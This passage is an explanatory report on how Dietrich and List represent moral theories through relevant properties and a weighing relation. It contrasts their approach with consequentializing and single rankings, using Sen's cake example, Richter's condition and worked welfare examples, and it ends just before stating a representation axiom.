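# Representing a moral theory by which properties matter and how they weigh

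## Moral theories, their verdicts and the limits of a single ranking

A moral theory is a general account of which actions are right or wrong and what makes them so. Utilitarianism, probably the best-known example, counts an action as right when no available alternative would produce more total welfare. Other theories are based on rights, promises, respect for persons or the will of God. Philosophers mostly state and compare such theories in prose, but some have used the mathematics of decision theory, the formal study of choice among options, to express very different theories in a common format. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, proposed a format with two parts. The first specifies which properties of the options matter morally in each choice situation, and the second specifies which sets of properties outweigh which. Together, the two parts yield the theory's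 judgements about particular actions and an explanation of those judgements.

The proposal to represent a moral theory by which properties matter and how they weigh is an alternative to a simpler format, a single ranking of the options from better to worse. Much of its design makes sense only in light of where the single ranking fails.

### What a theory permits and why

Two moral theories can count the same acts as right for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example. Utilitarians hold that an act is right because it maximizes happiness. On one theological view, an act is right because it accords with God's will, and God, being perfectly good, wills everyone to maximize happiness. Exactly the same acts are right on both views. But if a utilitarian and a believer in the theological view both became convinced that God wills something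 else, only the believer would have to revise the list of right acts.

The two views have the same "deontic content", Dietrich and List's term for all of a theory's verdicts about which options are permissible in which situations. A theory normally also offers reasons or principles behind its verdicts. Philosophers dispute whether two theories with the same deontic content are different theories. Either way, a format that records only verdicts cannot record those reasons or principles.

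Theories of right action also differ from theories of goodness. A theory of goodness (an "axiological" theory) ranks things such as states of affairs or consequences as better or worse, but does not by itself determine what anyone should do. A theory of right action (a "normative" theory) sorts actions into permissible and impermissible. Utilitarianism combines the two. It measures the goodness of consequences by total welfare, and holds that an action is right if its consequences are the best available. Someone could accept this measure of goodness but deny that people must always maximize it. Dietrich and List use "moral theory" to mean a theory of right action, whether or not it is based on a theory of goodness.

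### The rightness function

Dietrich and List begin their mathematical treatment of deontic content with a set of contexts. A context K is a situation in which an agent has to choose, and its menu, written [K], is the set of available options. A rightness function R assigns to each context K the set R(K) of options in [K] that are permissible according to the theory. If R(K) is the whole menu, the agent may choose any option. If R(K) has only one member, the agent must choose it. If R(K) is empty, every option is wrong and the agent faces a moral dilemma.

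Decision theorists have long studied choice functions, which assign to each menu the options that an agent chooses from it. A rightness function assigns the permissible options instead. The only formal difference is that a choice function normally has to pick something from every menu, whereas Dietrich and List allow dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. Because the mathematics is otherwise identical, decades of theorems about choice apply directly to morality.

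Those theorems mostly concern whether a ranking can account for a pattern of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate the idea with fruit. Someone who takes the apple whenever there is one, and the banana when the only alternative is a coconut, chooses as if ranking the apple first, the banana second and the coconut third. No ranking can account for the choices of someone who takes the apple from all three fruits but the banana when only those two are available, because the first choice requires ranking the apple at least as high as the banana and the second requires ranking it lower.

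Dietrich and List advise putting features of the situation into the context rather than the description of the option. The context can be as rich as needed, including the time, the history, the local culture and even who the agent is. The same option can then appear in several contexts, so one can ask whether something permissible in one would still be permissible in another. Dietrich and List set aside the further distinction between acts that are merely permissible and acts beyond the call of duty, though they note that a second function, which picks out what a saint would do, could record it.

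### Deriving every theory from one ranking

Utilitarianism by definition derives its verdicts from a ranking of outcomes. A more ambitious claim is that the verdicts of every other respectable moral theory can be derived from such a ranking too. Philosophers call finding this ranking "consequentializing" the theory. They take a theory that does not look consequentialist, such as a theory of duties, and construct one that gives the same verdicts but on which the right act is always the one with the best consequences.

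In 1993, James Dreier explained how to recast a moral theory in consequentialist form by counting whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If breaking promises is wrong according to the theory, then the fact that a promise has been broken becomes a bad consequence. The first of two steps in Baumann's account of the procedure, in *Going Algorithmic*, is to widen the notion of a consequence to cover everything that would be the case if the agent acted, including the fact that the agent has lied or kept their word. That is enough to make a broken promise count against an act even when it causes no harm.

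A single ranking of outcomes is not enough for duties that fall on each person separately. Suppose Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Under common-sense morality, he should not, yet two broken promises are presumably worse than one. Giving Abe's promise extra weight does not help, because Bert would then have to break his own promises whenever that allowed Abe to keep his, which common-sense morality also forbids. The consequentializer therefore lets the ranking vary with the agent, so that the outcome in which each person keeps his own promise is better relative to him. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder (2017) restates an absolute ban on lying as an instruction to each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

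Douglas Portmore and Dreier both later defended the general thesis that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. They had different purposes. Portmore finds something compelling in the consequentialist idea and hopes to keep it without utilitarianism's ugly implications. Dreier concludes that the line between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant, since a theory and its counterpart differ about as much as the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar has a more practical purpose. He wants a ranking so that he can apply decision theory to a theory of duties when the agent lacks information.

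The general method for producing the counterpart is to rank, in each situation, the outcomes of the permissible acts above the outcomes of the impermissible ones. This always works for a single situation if at least one act is permissible. Problems arise when the same ranking must also be used in other situations.

### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, looked for where consequentializing fails, and gave the consequentializer nearly every advantage. He let "the good" mean whatever agents ought to maximize, so that nobody could object that a counterpart theory's notion of goodness was strange. He also asked only for matching verdicts, not matching explanations. But he insisted that there be exactly one thing to maximize. In his model, the options are possible worlds, and a theory is consequentialist if its permissible options are always the top-ranked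 ones in a single ranking that is complete (it compares any two worlds) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c).

Brown proved that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions. Agent Neutrality requires that two agents facing the same menu have the same permissible options. No Moral Dilemmas requires that every menu have at least one permissible option. Dominance requires that if x is permissible and y impermissible on some menu containing both, then y is impermissible on every menu that contains x.

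The main step of the proof shows that these conditions force the ranking to be transitive. The ranking counts a as at least as good as b if a is permissible when only the two are available. Suppose that a is permissible against b, and b against c, but a is impermissible against c. By Dominance, a is impermissible when all three are available. If b were permissible there, it would dominate a, and a would be impermissible against b, contrary to the supposition. So b is impermissible too, and the same reasoning applied to b and c shows that c is impermissible. No option is then permissible, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas.

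Recognizable theories violate each condition. Agent Neutrality fails for a theory that forbids me to violate a right even to prevent you from violating two. No Moral Dilemmas fails for a theory with absolute prohibitions that can conflict. Brown's counterexample to Dominance is "satisficing utilitarianism", which permits an option if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 100 is permissible and the 80 is not. If an option worth 60 replaces the 120, the cut-off falls to 80, so the 80 becomes permissible although the 100 is still available.

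Dreier can reply that a theory which generates dilemmas is implausible anyway, and Brown is happy for consequentialism to rule them out. Martin Peterson prefers to accommodate dilemmas with a circular ranking, in which every option is outranked by some alternative, but this means giving up transitivity. Brown argues against agent-relative rankings on the grounds that no verdict ever depends on comparing a world as it stands relative to Abe with a world as it stands relative to Bert. We can therefore change those comparisons at will, so many rankings fit the verdicts equally well and there is no single thing called the good. He rejects rankings that vary with the available options for the same reason. A consequentializer who never cared about uniqueness can reply that any of these rankings will do. Brown admits that "consequentialism" has no uniquely correct definition, and that his Agent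 Neutrality condition would lose its force if we considered only realistic choices, because different agents might never face the same possible worlds. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, denies that the relativity is needed, arguing that ordinary, agent-neutral goodness is consistent with such constraints on each agent.

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?* that the real trouble lies with standard theories such as Aristotle's and Kant's, rather than with Brown's examples, which he considers specially configured alternatives. Some of these theories' verdicts concern the reasons for which a person acts. A gangster who pays for his coffee only because paying is less trouble than robbing the barista does the right thing without acting rightly. A ranking that ignores his reasons misses the verdict that he does not act rightly,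 and one that includes them, Hurley argues, merely reproduces the original theory. Part of this objection also applies to rightness functions, because a function from menus to permissible options can capture such verdicts only if the descriptions of the options mention motives.

### Sen's cake

A much humbler case shows the difficulty with a single ranking more starkly than any of these. It comes from the economist Amartya Sen, and Dietrich and List retell it as follows. At a dinner party a guest may choose among a big, a medium and a small piece of cake. Politeness rules out taking the biggest piece, because that would be greedy, and allows either of the others. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest one left, and only the small piece is permissible. In symbols:

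R({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}

R({medium, small}) = {small}

Write x ≽ y for "x beats or ties with y". A ranking accounts for a rightness function if the permissible options in each context are those that beat or tie with everything on the menu:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : x ≽ y for every y ∈ [K]}

In the cake example, medium is permissible from the full plate, so it must beat or tie with everything on that plate, including small and itself. Since the reduced plate holds only medium and small, medium should be permissible there too, but it is not. Therefore, no binary relation over the three pieces gives both verdicts. This argument does not assume that the ranking is transitive or complete, or that it measures goodness.

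The cake example violates Brown's Dominance condition if the pieces are treated as the options, though Brown does not discuss the example. On the reduced plate, taking the small piece is permissible and taking the medium piece is not. Dominance therefore implies that taking the medium piece is impermissible whenever the small one is available. But on the full plate, where the small piece is also available, taking the medium piece is permissible.

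Sen himself was interested in rationality. Economists had treated certain patterns of choice as inconsistent in themselves, whatever the chooser's aims. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that this idea is confused, because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. The polite guest looks inconsistent only to an observer who does not know about politeness. Sen (1997) made the related point in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about the process of choosing, including who does the choosing, as well as the outcome.

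Reversals of this sort can have different sources. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, compare Sen's examples with an older one from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner orders fish when the menu offers steak and fish, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The diner wants a good steak, and only good restaurants serve snails. The longer menu is evidence about the steak, and one can state what the diner cares about without mentioning menus. This is not possible for the polite guest, who cares whether a piece of cake is the biggest on offer, because that depends on the other pieces. The guest's reversal is therefore harder to explain by saying that the guest has learned something new.

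### Richter's condition

Marcel Richter found the exact dividing line between choice functions that some binary relation can account for and those that none can. Dietrich and List restate his 1971 result for rightness functions, and checked that it survives when dilemmas are possible. In words, the condition is this: if an option x in a context K has, for each option on K's menu, been permissible somewhere while that option was available, then x is permissible in K. In symbols, for every context K and every x ∈ [K]:

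if for every y ∈ [K] there is a context K′ with x ∈ R(K′) and y ∈ [K′], then x ∈ R(K).

The condition is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose some relation ≽ accounts for the verdicts. If x is permissible in a context K′ where y is available, then x ≽ y. So if, for each option on K's menu, x is permissible in some context where that option is available, then x beats or ties with everything on the menu and must be permissible in K. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and let x ≽ y mean that x is permissible in at least one context where y is available. Every permissible option then beats or ties with everything on its menu, and the condition guarantees that no impermissible option does. The cake verdicts violate the condition, because medium is permissible on the full plate, where both medium and small are available.

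Richter's condition guarantees a relation, but not necessarily a transitive one. People usually assume that betterness is transitive, and that requires more of the verdicts. For choice functions that always select something, the exact requirement is the congruence axiom, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it, following an earlier paper of Richter's. An option x is linked to y if x is permissible in some context where y is available, or if a series of such steps leads from x to y. When x is linked to y, the axiom forbids any context in which both are available and y is permissible but x is not.

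Some real theories meet one of the two requirements but not the other. Satisficing utilitarianism satisfies Richter's condition, since its verdicts come from the relation "has at least 0.8 times as much welfare as". That relation is not transitive, because 80 is at least 0.8 times 100, and 100 is at least 0.8 times 120, but 80 is less than 0.8 times 120. Dietrich and List give a simpler example with three options, a, b and c. Option b is impermissible whenever a is available, and every option is otherwise permissible. The verdicts on pairs require b ≽ c and c ≽ a but rule out b ≽ a, so the relation is not transitive.

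One of Brown's invented theories produces this pattern. It forbids an option only if some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose option a gives two units of welfare to the first of two people and none to the second, b gives one unit to the first and none to the second, and c gives none to the first and one unit to the second. The theory forbids b when a is available, but neither a nor b can be compared with c without weighing one person's gain against another's. So a relation over the options can at least reproduce the verdicts of these two theories, even if "better than" is a doubtful name for it, but no relation can reproduce the verdicts in the polite guest's case.

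### Putting the context into the option

The obvious reply is that the description "the medium piece" leaves out whether a bigger piece is available. Taking the medium piece is modest when there is a bigger one and greedy when it is the biggest, so a ranking should treat these as two options.

The reply works for every rightness function that leaves at least one option permissible in each context, provided each option's description includes its context. Dietrich and List replace each option x by the pair ⟨x, K⟩, "x as chosen in context K". The cake example then has five options, three from the full plate and two from the reduced one. A ranking recovers the verdicts if it places medium-from-three level with small-from-three and above big-from-three, and small-from-two above medium-from-two. Each new option occurs in only one context, so the verdicts about one plate cannot conflict with those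 about the other.

If an option counts as a different option in each context, a ranking can be built even for a rule that tells guests, for no reason, to take the biggest piece from one plate and the smallest from the next. Such a ranking only restates the list of verdicts. It gives no guidance about a third plate, and because no option appears in more than one context, we cannot even ask whether what is permissible in one would be permissible in another.

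Bhattacharyya and colleagues let the modeller specify, for each option, which differences between menus count. If none count, the test is the ordinary one, and if all count, any choice function passes. In the cake example, the only distinction needed is whether a piece is the biggest on offer. A ranking that puts every piece described as not the biggest above every piece described as the biggest, and treats the pieces within each group as equal, gives the right verdicts for both plates and for new ones. This is an improvement, but the moral insight lies in choosing that distinction, which the ranking did not supply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take the relevant distinctions as given from outside the model and agree that Sen's argument about motives still holds under their reformulation.

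They also discuss an approach from Bossert and Suzumura, in which norms first remove certain options from the menu and a ranking then decides among the rest. This handles the cake example too, since politeness rules out the biggest piece and the remaining pieces tie. The drawback is that nothing can outweigh the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a man who loves mangoes and has not tasted one for five years. He might take the last mango from the tray, although he would leave the last pear. If considerations like politeness can be outweighed, a model needs some way to weigh them against others, and removing options from the menu does not provide one.

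### What makes an option better

Dietrich and List have a further objection, which applies even where a ranking exists and needs no tricks. If x is permissible and y is not, the ranking explains this only by the fact that x is better than y. It contains no information about what makes x better, since it treats each option as a point with no internal features.

They had met the same difficulty in studying individual choice. Their 2016 paper calls it the "explanatory problem" of classical choice theory. Someone who became a teacher rather than a banker explains very little by saying "I preferred it". A more informative explanation is that this person saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and prop up the economic status quo, and cared more about the first set of properties.

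On the project page *Reasons, rationality, and choice*, List traces his joint work with Dietrich back to a 2011 paper on how preferences change without new information. Two 2013 papers, including *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, developed a model in which an agent's preferences over options depend on the properties that motivate the agent. These early models took the motivating properties as given. The 2016 paper modelled choices instead of preferences and let them depend on context in two ways. Different properties can motivate the agent in different contexts, and some of these properties can concern how an option relates to the alternatives, such as being the biggest piece. One component of the model specifies which properties the agent cares about in each context, and the other is a preference relation over bundles of properties. In 2017 Dietrich and List adapted this model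 to morality, replacing the motivating properties with morally relevant ones and the preference relation with a relation of outweighing.

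## Building the representation: relevant properties and their weighing

To put a moral theory into Dietrich and List's format, one first describes the options and the contexts and lists the properties that might matter morally. One then specifies which of these properties do matter in each context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. A formula converts these specifications into the permissible options for each context.

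A small example can run through the steps. An official must choose among three policies, which differ only in how well off they leave three people:

A = (12, 4, 4)

B = (6, 6, 6)

C = (9, 3, 3)

Each person is entitled to a welfare level of 6, perhaps because of work already done. Dietrich and List describe three theories for choices of this kind, and each implies a different verdict here. The numbers were invented for this report as an illustration.

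### Three kinds of property

The options in the example are distributions of welfare. A context consists of a menu of distributions together with each person's entitlement. Entitlements belong to the context because the same distribution could be available to people with different entitlements.

A property is a feature that an option has or lacks in a context. Formally, it picks out a set of option-context pairs ⟨x, K⟩. Dietrich and List sort properties by whether having them depends on the option, the context, or both.

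An option property depends on the option alone. Option A has the property "total welfare is 20" whatever the alternatives and people's entitlements are. A context property depends on the context alone, so in a given context either every option has it or none does. "Everyone has an entitlement of 6" and "at least three options are available" are context properties. A relational property depends on both the option and the context. "Person 2 gets her entitlement" is relational because option A gives her 4, which is enough if her entitlement is 4 but too little if it is 6. Dietrich and List call both relational and context properties "context-related".

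An option either has a property, in this sense, or lacks it. A quantity such as total welfare is therefore represented by a family of properties, one for each possible amount, and every option has exactly one of them. Properties are also neutral, in that a later step determines whether having a property such as "total welfare is 20" or "violates someone's right to privacy" counts for or against an option.

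The list of candidate, or "admissible", properties has to be chosen before the next step. Its limits matter because a long enough list makes it possible to represent any set of verdicts.

### The relevance function

The relevance function N assigns to each context K a set N(K) of admissible properties that matter there. For utilitarianism, N(K) is always the set of all total-welfare properties. This set does not specify which properties any particular option has. It includes "total welfare is 1,000", although no policy available to the official comes near that total.

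To see an option as the theory sees it, take all the admissible properties that the option has in the context, written P(x, K), and keep only the relevant ones:

N(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ N(K)

For a utilitarian, N(A, K) contains only the property "total welfare is 20". It excludes everything else about A, including the fact that one person gets three times as much as each of the others.

The set of relevant properties, N(K), can differ between contexts. For example, a theory might require officials to maximize total welfare in an emergency and satisfy entitlements at other times. Total-welfare properties are then relevant in emergencies and entitlement properties otherwise, so the official should choose A in an emergency and B on an ordinary day, even though the menu and the entitlements are the same.

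Dietrich and List impose one constraint on this kind of variation. If two contexts have the same context properties, then the same properties must be relevant in both. Writing P(K) for the set of admissible context properties that K has:

if P(K) = P(K′), then N(K) = N(K′)

The reasoning is that anyone who thinks different things matter in two situations should be able to point to a difference between them that explains why. The emergency theory meets this condition only if "there is an emergency" is on the list of admissible properties. That property need not be relevant itself, since it can determine which properties the official should consider without being one of them.

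Weak-willed William, a character in Dietrich and List's earlier model of individual choice, shows how this works. He cares about the size of a fruit, but more about politeness, which for him means not taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple, because he ranks {small, polite} above {big}. When a small chocolate-covered pear is added to the basket, the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness, and he takes the banana, because he ranks {big} above {small}. His ranking of sets of properties stays the same, and only the selection of relevant properties changes. William's lapse is psychological, but a moral theory can have the same structure. In slides for a 2017 talk, Dietrich and List gave a stylised example of such a theory, in which politeness stops mattering to the choice of a sweet if the basket contains a Mars or a Snickers.

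### The weighing relation

The other half of the representation is a weighing relation, written ⊵, which compares sets of properties. S ⊵ S′ means that S outweighs or ties with S′. If S′ ⊵ S also holds, the two sets tie, written S ≡ S′. Otherwise, S strictly outweighs S′, written S ▷ S′. The relation compares sets because an option often has several relevant properties at once, and their combined force may not follow from the force of each one alone.

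A relevance function and a weighing relation together make up a reasons structure, ⟨N, ⊵⟩. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with the set belonging to every available option:

R(K) = {x ∈ [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y ∈ [K]}

This has the same form as the formula for a single ranking of options, except that the relation now holds between sets of properties. An option's set can change from one context to another while the relation stays fixed.

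### Three theories applied to one choice

Utilitarianism has the simplest reasons structure of the three theories. The relevant properties in every context are those of the form "total welfare is w", and {total welfare is w} ⊵ {total welfare is w′} exactly when w ≥ w′. The totals for A, B and C are 20, 18 and 15, so only A is permissible.

On the entitlement-satisfaction theory, the official should satisfy as many people's entitlements as possible. There is one relevant property for each person, "this person gets at least their entitlement". One set of properties outweighs or ties with another if it contains at least as many of these properties. Policy B is the only permissible option because it satisfies all three people's entitlements, while policies A and C each satisfy only person 1's.

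Dietrich and List represent satisficing utilitarianism with only one relevant property, here called "good enough", which an option has if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. The set {good enough} ties with itself and strictly outweighs the empty set ∅. With A on the menu, the cut-off is 0.8 × 20 = 16. A and B meet it and C does not, so A and B are both permissible.

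| Option | Utilitarianism | Entitlement satisfaction | Satisficing utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 4, 4) | {total is 20} | {person 1 satisfied} | {good enough} |
| B = (6, 6, 6) | {total is 18} | {persons 1, 2 and 3 satisfied} | {good enough} |
| C = (9, 3, 3) | {total is 15} | {person 1 satisfied} | ∅ |
| Permissible | A | B | A and B |

Changing the context shows how the theories differ. If we remove A from the menu, the satisficing cut-off falls to 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. C now meets it, so satisficing permits both B and C, while the other two theories permit only B. C itself hasn't changed, but "good enough" is a relational property, and C gains it when A is removed. We could also get the same verdicts without a relational property by moving the factor of 0.8 into the weighing relation.

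Suppose A is restored, and person 1 is entitled to 12 and the others to 4 each. Policy A then satisfies everyone, B satisfies two people and C satisfies nobody, so the entitlement theory's verdict changes from B to A. The verdicts of utilitarianism and satisficing utilitarianism stay the same because neither depends on entitlements.

The example also shows a weakness in the entitlement theory. If every entitlement is 6 and only A and C are available, each policy satisfies one person's entitlement, so the official may choose C even though everyone is worse off under C than under A. Dietrich and List mention that such ties could be broken by minimizing the total amount by which people fall short of their entitlements. The shortfall is 2 + 2 = 4 under A and 3 + 3 = 6 under C, so the amended theory permits only A. In the formalism, this means adding properties of the form "the total shortfall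 is d" to the relevant ones and using them to break ties between sets that contain equally many satisfied entitlements.

According to the entitlement theory, A is wrong because it satisfies one person's entitlement, while B would satisfy three. The reasons structure includes this explanation, which a bare ranking leaves out.

### The cake verdicts

We can represent the choices of Sen's dinner guest with only one relevant property, "not the largest piece on offer", which we can call M for "modest". The set {M} ties with itself and strictly outweighs ∅. On the full plate, the medium and small pieces each have the set {M} and the big piece has ∅, so the guest may take either the medium or the small piece. On the reduced plate, the medium piece is the largest, so its set is ∅. The small piece still has {M}, so it is the only permissible choice.

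The two verdicts conflicted under a relation over the pieces themselves, but they no longer do. The verdict on the full plate requires {M} ≡ {M}, and the verdict on the reduced plate requires {M} ▷ ∅. The same structure covers plates that Sen did not describe. For example, if a plate holds five pieces of different sizes, the guest may take any but the largest.

If only one piece is left, its set is ∅, since it is the largest on offer. Whether the guest may take it depends on whether ∅ ties with itself, which Sen's two plates leave open. If it does tie, the guest may take the last piece. If it does not, taking it is wrong even when there is nothing else to choose. (A guest who can decline has another option, and the menu should include it.)

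Discussing individual choice, Dietrich and List gave two reasons not to count the medium piece as two options, one for each set of relevant properties. A modeller does not know in advance which properties a person will care about, and in an ordinary sense it is the same piece of cake on both plates. The second reason also applies to morality. The facts of the case, including what is on the plate, can be described before anyone has decided what matters, and people with different moral theories can then disagree about the same options.

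The structure can also represent manners that have exceptions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a man who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, except to get a mango. The relevant properties can be "is a mango" and "is not the last of its kind". Suppose {is a mango} strictly outweighs {is not the last of its kind}, which strictly outweighs ∅. Then the man takes the last mango rather than one of two pears, but takes one of two apples rather than the last pear.

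### What belongs among the relevant properties

The formula does not settle what should go into N(K). Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, which is mainly about their account of individual choice. He sees the account as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis that evaluates each alternative by a list of its attributes. Their version is new in letting the list change with the context. Schwarz likes the underlying theory but doubts that Dietrich and List have explained what it is for a property to be a reason. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model that considers only the colour of the cup and ranks red above blue predicts your preference as well as one based on taste.

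This objection is much stronger when we have only a list of verdicts and want to work out the reasons behind them than when we are writing down a moral theory that someone has already stated. Utilitarians, for example, tell us that welfare matters, so we don't have to consider cups when we represent their view.

Schwarz also points out that many things we ordinarily call reasons would not appear in N(K). Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it matters only because it affects whether you stay dry and warm, which is what you care about. A patient's allergy to penicillin gives a utilitarian doctor a reason to prescribe something else, but the only relevant properties for a utilitarian are amounts of total welfare.

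It seems better to accept Schwarz's distinction and reserve N(K) for what ultimately matters according to the theory. Facts like the rain or the allergy then come in earlier, when we work out which properties each option has. The alternative is to include rain in the model as a context property. All the options on a menu share their context properties, so rain could not favour one option over another by itself, but it could affect how other properties weigh. For example, {raining, umbrella} might outweigh {raining}, while ∅ outweighs {umbrella}. This would give the right verdicts, but the model would treat rain as mattering in its own right.

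### Gaps, cycles and dilemmas

Dietrich and List do not require the weighing relation to be as orderly as it has been in the examples so far. It may leave some sets of properties unranked or rank sets in a cycle, and a set need not tie with itself. Any of these can produce a moral dilemma.

In some representations, a set of properties does not tie with itself. Robert Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", on which agents should minimize the number of rights violations. This theory never leads to a dilemma on a finite menu, because some option always involves the fewest violations. A stricter theory permits only acts that violate no rights. To represent it, Dietrich and List let the empty set, which stands for no violations, outweigh every set, while no other set outweighs or ties with anything, including itself. If every available option violates some right, then none is permissible.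 Some people hold that murder is wrong even if it is the only thing an agent can do. The formula can also give this verdict, because it compares each option with every option on the menu, including itself, and murder fails the comparison with itself.

It is less clear that unranked sets should lead to dilemmas. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) describes a case in which terrorists threaten to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, with no loss of life, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent one of these events but not both. After thinking as hard as he can, he concludes that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. An option is "optimal" if it is at least as good as every alternative and "maximal" if no alternative is better. Neither of Ashraf's options is optimal, but both are maximal, and Sen argues that this is enough for Ashraf to reasonably choose either.

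Under the formula above, which asks for something like optimality, both of Ashraf's options would be impermissible. Dietrich and List therefore consider two other ways of getting from a reasons structure to verdicts, which makes three rules in all:

- The outweigh-all rule, their default, permits x if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available y.
- The never-outweighed rule permits x if there is no available y with N(y, K) ▷ N(x, K).
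- The outweigh-most rule counts, for each option x, the available options y with N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K), and permits the options with the highest count.

All three rules give the same results for policies A, B and C. Their results can differ when some sets are unranked or the relation is cyclic.

Dietrich and List illustrate the never-outweighed rule with a theory on which all the available options have incommensurable sets of relevant properties and all are permissible for that reason. The never-outweighed rule gives this verdict directly. The outweigh-all rule can give it only if we record the sets as tied, which misrepresents the theory. In Ashraf's case, for example, if the destruction of Nineveh tied with a thousand deaths, then, assuming transitivity, it would be strictly worse than 999 deaths. But someone who finds the two outcomes unrankable need not think that one fewer death would make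 the destruction worse.

"Incommensurable" here has to mean "unranked". As Sen notes, things without a common unit are often easy to rank. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples, for example, has no trouble choosing between them. He also distinguishes between gaps in a ranking that remain after all reasoning is done and tentative gaps that more information or thought might fill. Buridan's ass starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, though one may well have been. A missing comparison in a weighing relation could be either kind of gap, and the formalism does not distinguish them. In Sen's view, choosing a maximal option is reasonable in both cases.

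The outweigh-most rule is designed for cycles. Dietrich and List imagine a theory that permits only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only z from {z, x}, but permits all three when all are available. If each option has the same relevant properties in every context, then x's set of properties must strictly outweigh y's, y's must outweigh z's, and z's must outweigh x's. When all three are available, each option is strictly outweighed by another, so none outweighs or ties with all the others, and neither of the other rules permits anything. But each option outweighs or ties with exactly two options, counting itself, so the outweigh-most rule permits all three.

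The same problem is familiar from voting. One majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and another c to a, so that every candidate is beaten by some other. In *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein survey ways of choosing winners from such patterns. One of them, Copeland's rule, selects the alternatives that beat the most others, and is the counterpart of the outweigh-most rule. In an example from the survey, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Copeland's rule selects a and b, with two wins each, but if c and d are removed, it selects only a. This should worry anyone who wants to use the rule in ethics, because it means that b is permissible at first but becomes wrong when two options that were already wrong are removed.

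Unranked sets cause further trouble for the outweigh-most rule. Suppose Ashraf has a third option, in which the terrorists destroy Nineveh and a second historic city but kill nobody. This is worse than losing Nineveh alone, but suppose it too is unranked against a thousand deaths. Losing Nineveh alone now outweighs or ties with two options, counting itself, while each of the others ties only with itself. The rule would therefore require Ashraf to save the thousand people at the cost of Nineveh alone, only because a worse version of that choice had become available. The never-outweighed rule still lets him choose either of his original options.

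The rules also differ over when dilemmas are possible:

| Options available | Outweigh-all | Never-outweighed | Outweigh-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, whose set does not tie with itself | none permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Two, with unranked sets | none permissible | both permissible | both permissible |
| Three, in a cycle | none permissible | none permissible | all permissible |

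Under the outweigh-all rule, a dilemma can arise on a menu of any size. Under the never-outweighed rule, a dilemma on a finite menu requires at least three options, since no set strictly outweighs itself and no two sets strictly outweigh each other. Under the outweigh-most rule, dilemmas cannot arise on finite menus, because some option always has the highest count. So only the outweigh-all rule can represent the view that murder is wrong even when it is the only option.

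Despite these differences, Dietrich and List show that one rule can often reproduce another's verdicts. Any verdicts that a reasons structure yields under the never-outweighed rule also follow from some structure under the outweigh-all rule. The second structure keeps N and turns every unranked pair of sets into a tie. An option then outweighs or ties with everything exactly when nothing strictly outweighed it before. If a structure never produces a dilemma under the outweigh-all rule, the outweigh-most rule gives the same verdicts on finite menus. At least one option then outweighs or ties with every option on the menu, so the options with the highest count are exactly those that do.

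Dietrich and List nevertheless treat the three rules as different in meaning, and suggest classifying moral theories by the rule they use. That seems right, since recording Ashraf's unranked options as tied would preserve the verdict but lose his reason for it. This also means that we need a rule, in addition to a relevance function and a weighing relation, to fully determine a theory's verdicts.

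### Acts beyond the call of duty

Philosophers call acts that go beyond duty "supererogatory". To record them, Dietrich and List suggest a second function, H, which assigns to each context K the options that a saint or hero would choose. These options must all be permissible, so H(K) is a subset of R(K). An option is supererogatory if it belongs to H(K) and some other permissible option does not.

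Suppose that the official accepts satisficing utilitarianism and that a saint would always choose the highest total. From the full menu, A and B are permissible and the saint chooses A, so A is supererogatory, meaning it goes beyond duty. Without A, B and C are permissible and the saint chooses B, so B changes from merely permissible to supererogatory.

The official's reasons structure does not yield H, because A and B have the same set of relevant properties, {good enough}. Representing the saint's choices therefore requires a different reasons structure, and utilitarianism's works in this case. If someone accepts utilitarianism as the standard of permissibility, however, A is the only permissible policy on the full menu, and even a saint could do no more than duty requires.

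## Choosing the admissible properties and testing whether a representation exists

Often we know only a theory's verdicts, or someone's judgements about a range of cases, and have a hunch about which properties explain them. Dietrich and List proved a theorem that determines, for a given list of admissible properties and a set of verdicts, whether any reasons structure built from the list yields those verdicts under their default rule, the outweigh-all rule. The answer depends heavily on the list, and is always yes if the list is long enough.

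### The test

The test is Richter's condition with sets of properties in place of options. P(x, K) is again the set of all admissible properties that option x has in context K, including the properties of the context itself. In their 2017 paper, Dietrich and List call a set S "sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of" a set S′ if, in at least one context, an option whose admissible properties are exactly S is permissible while an option whose admissible properties are exactly S′ is available. A rightness function R has a representation if and only if it satisfies this axiom for every context K and every x ∈ [K]:

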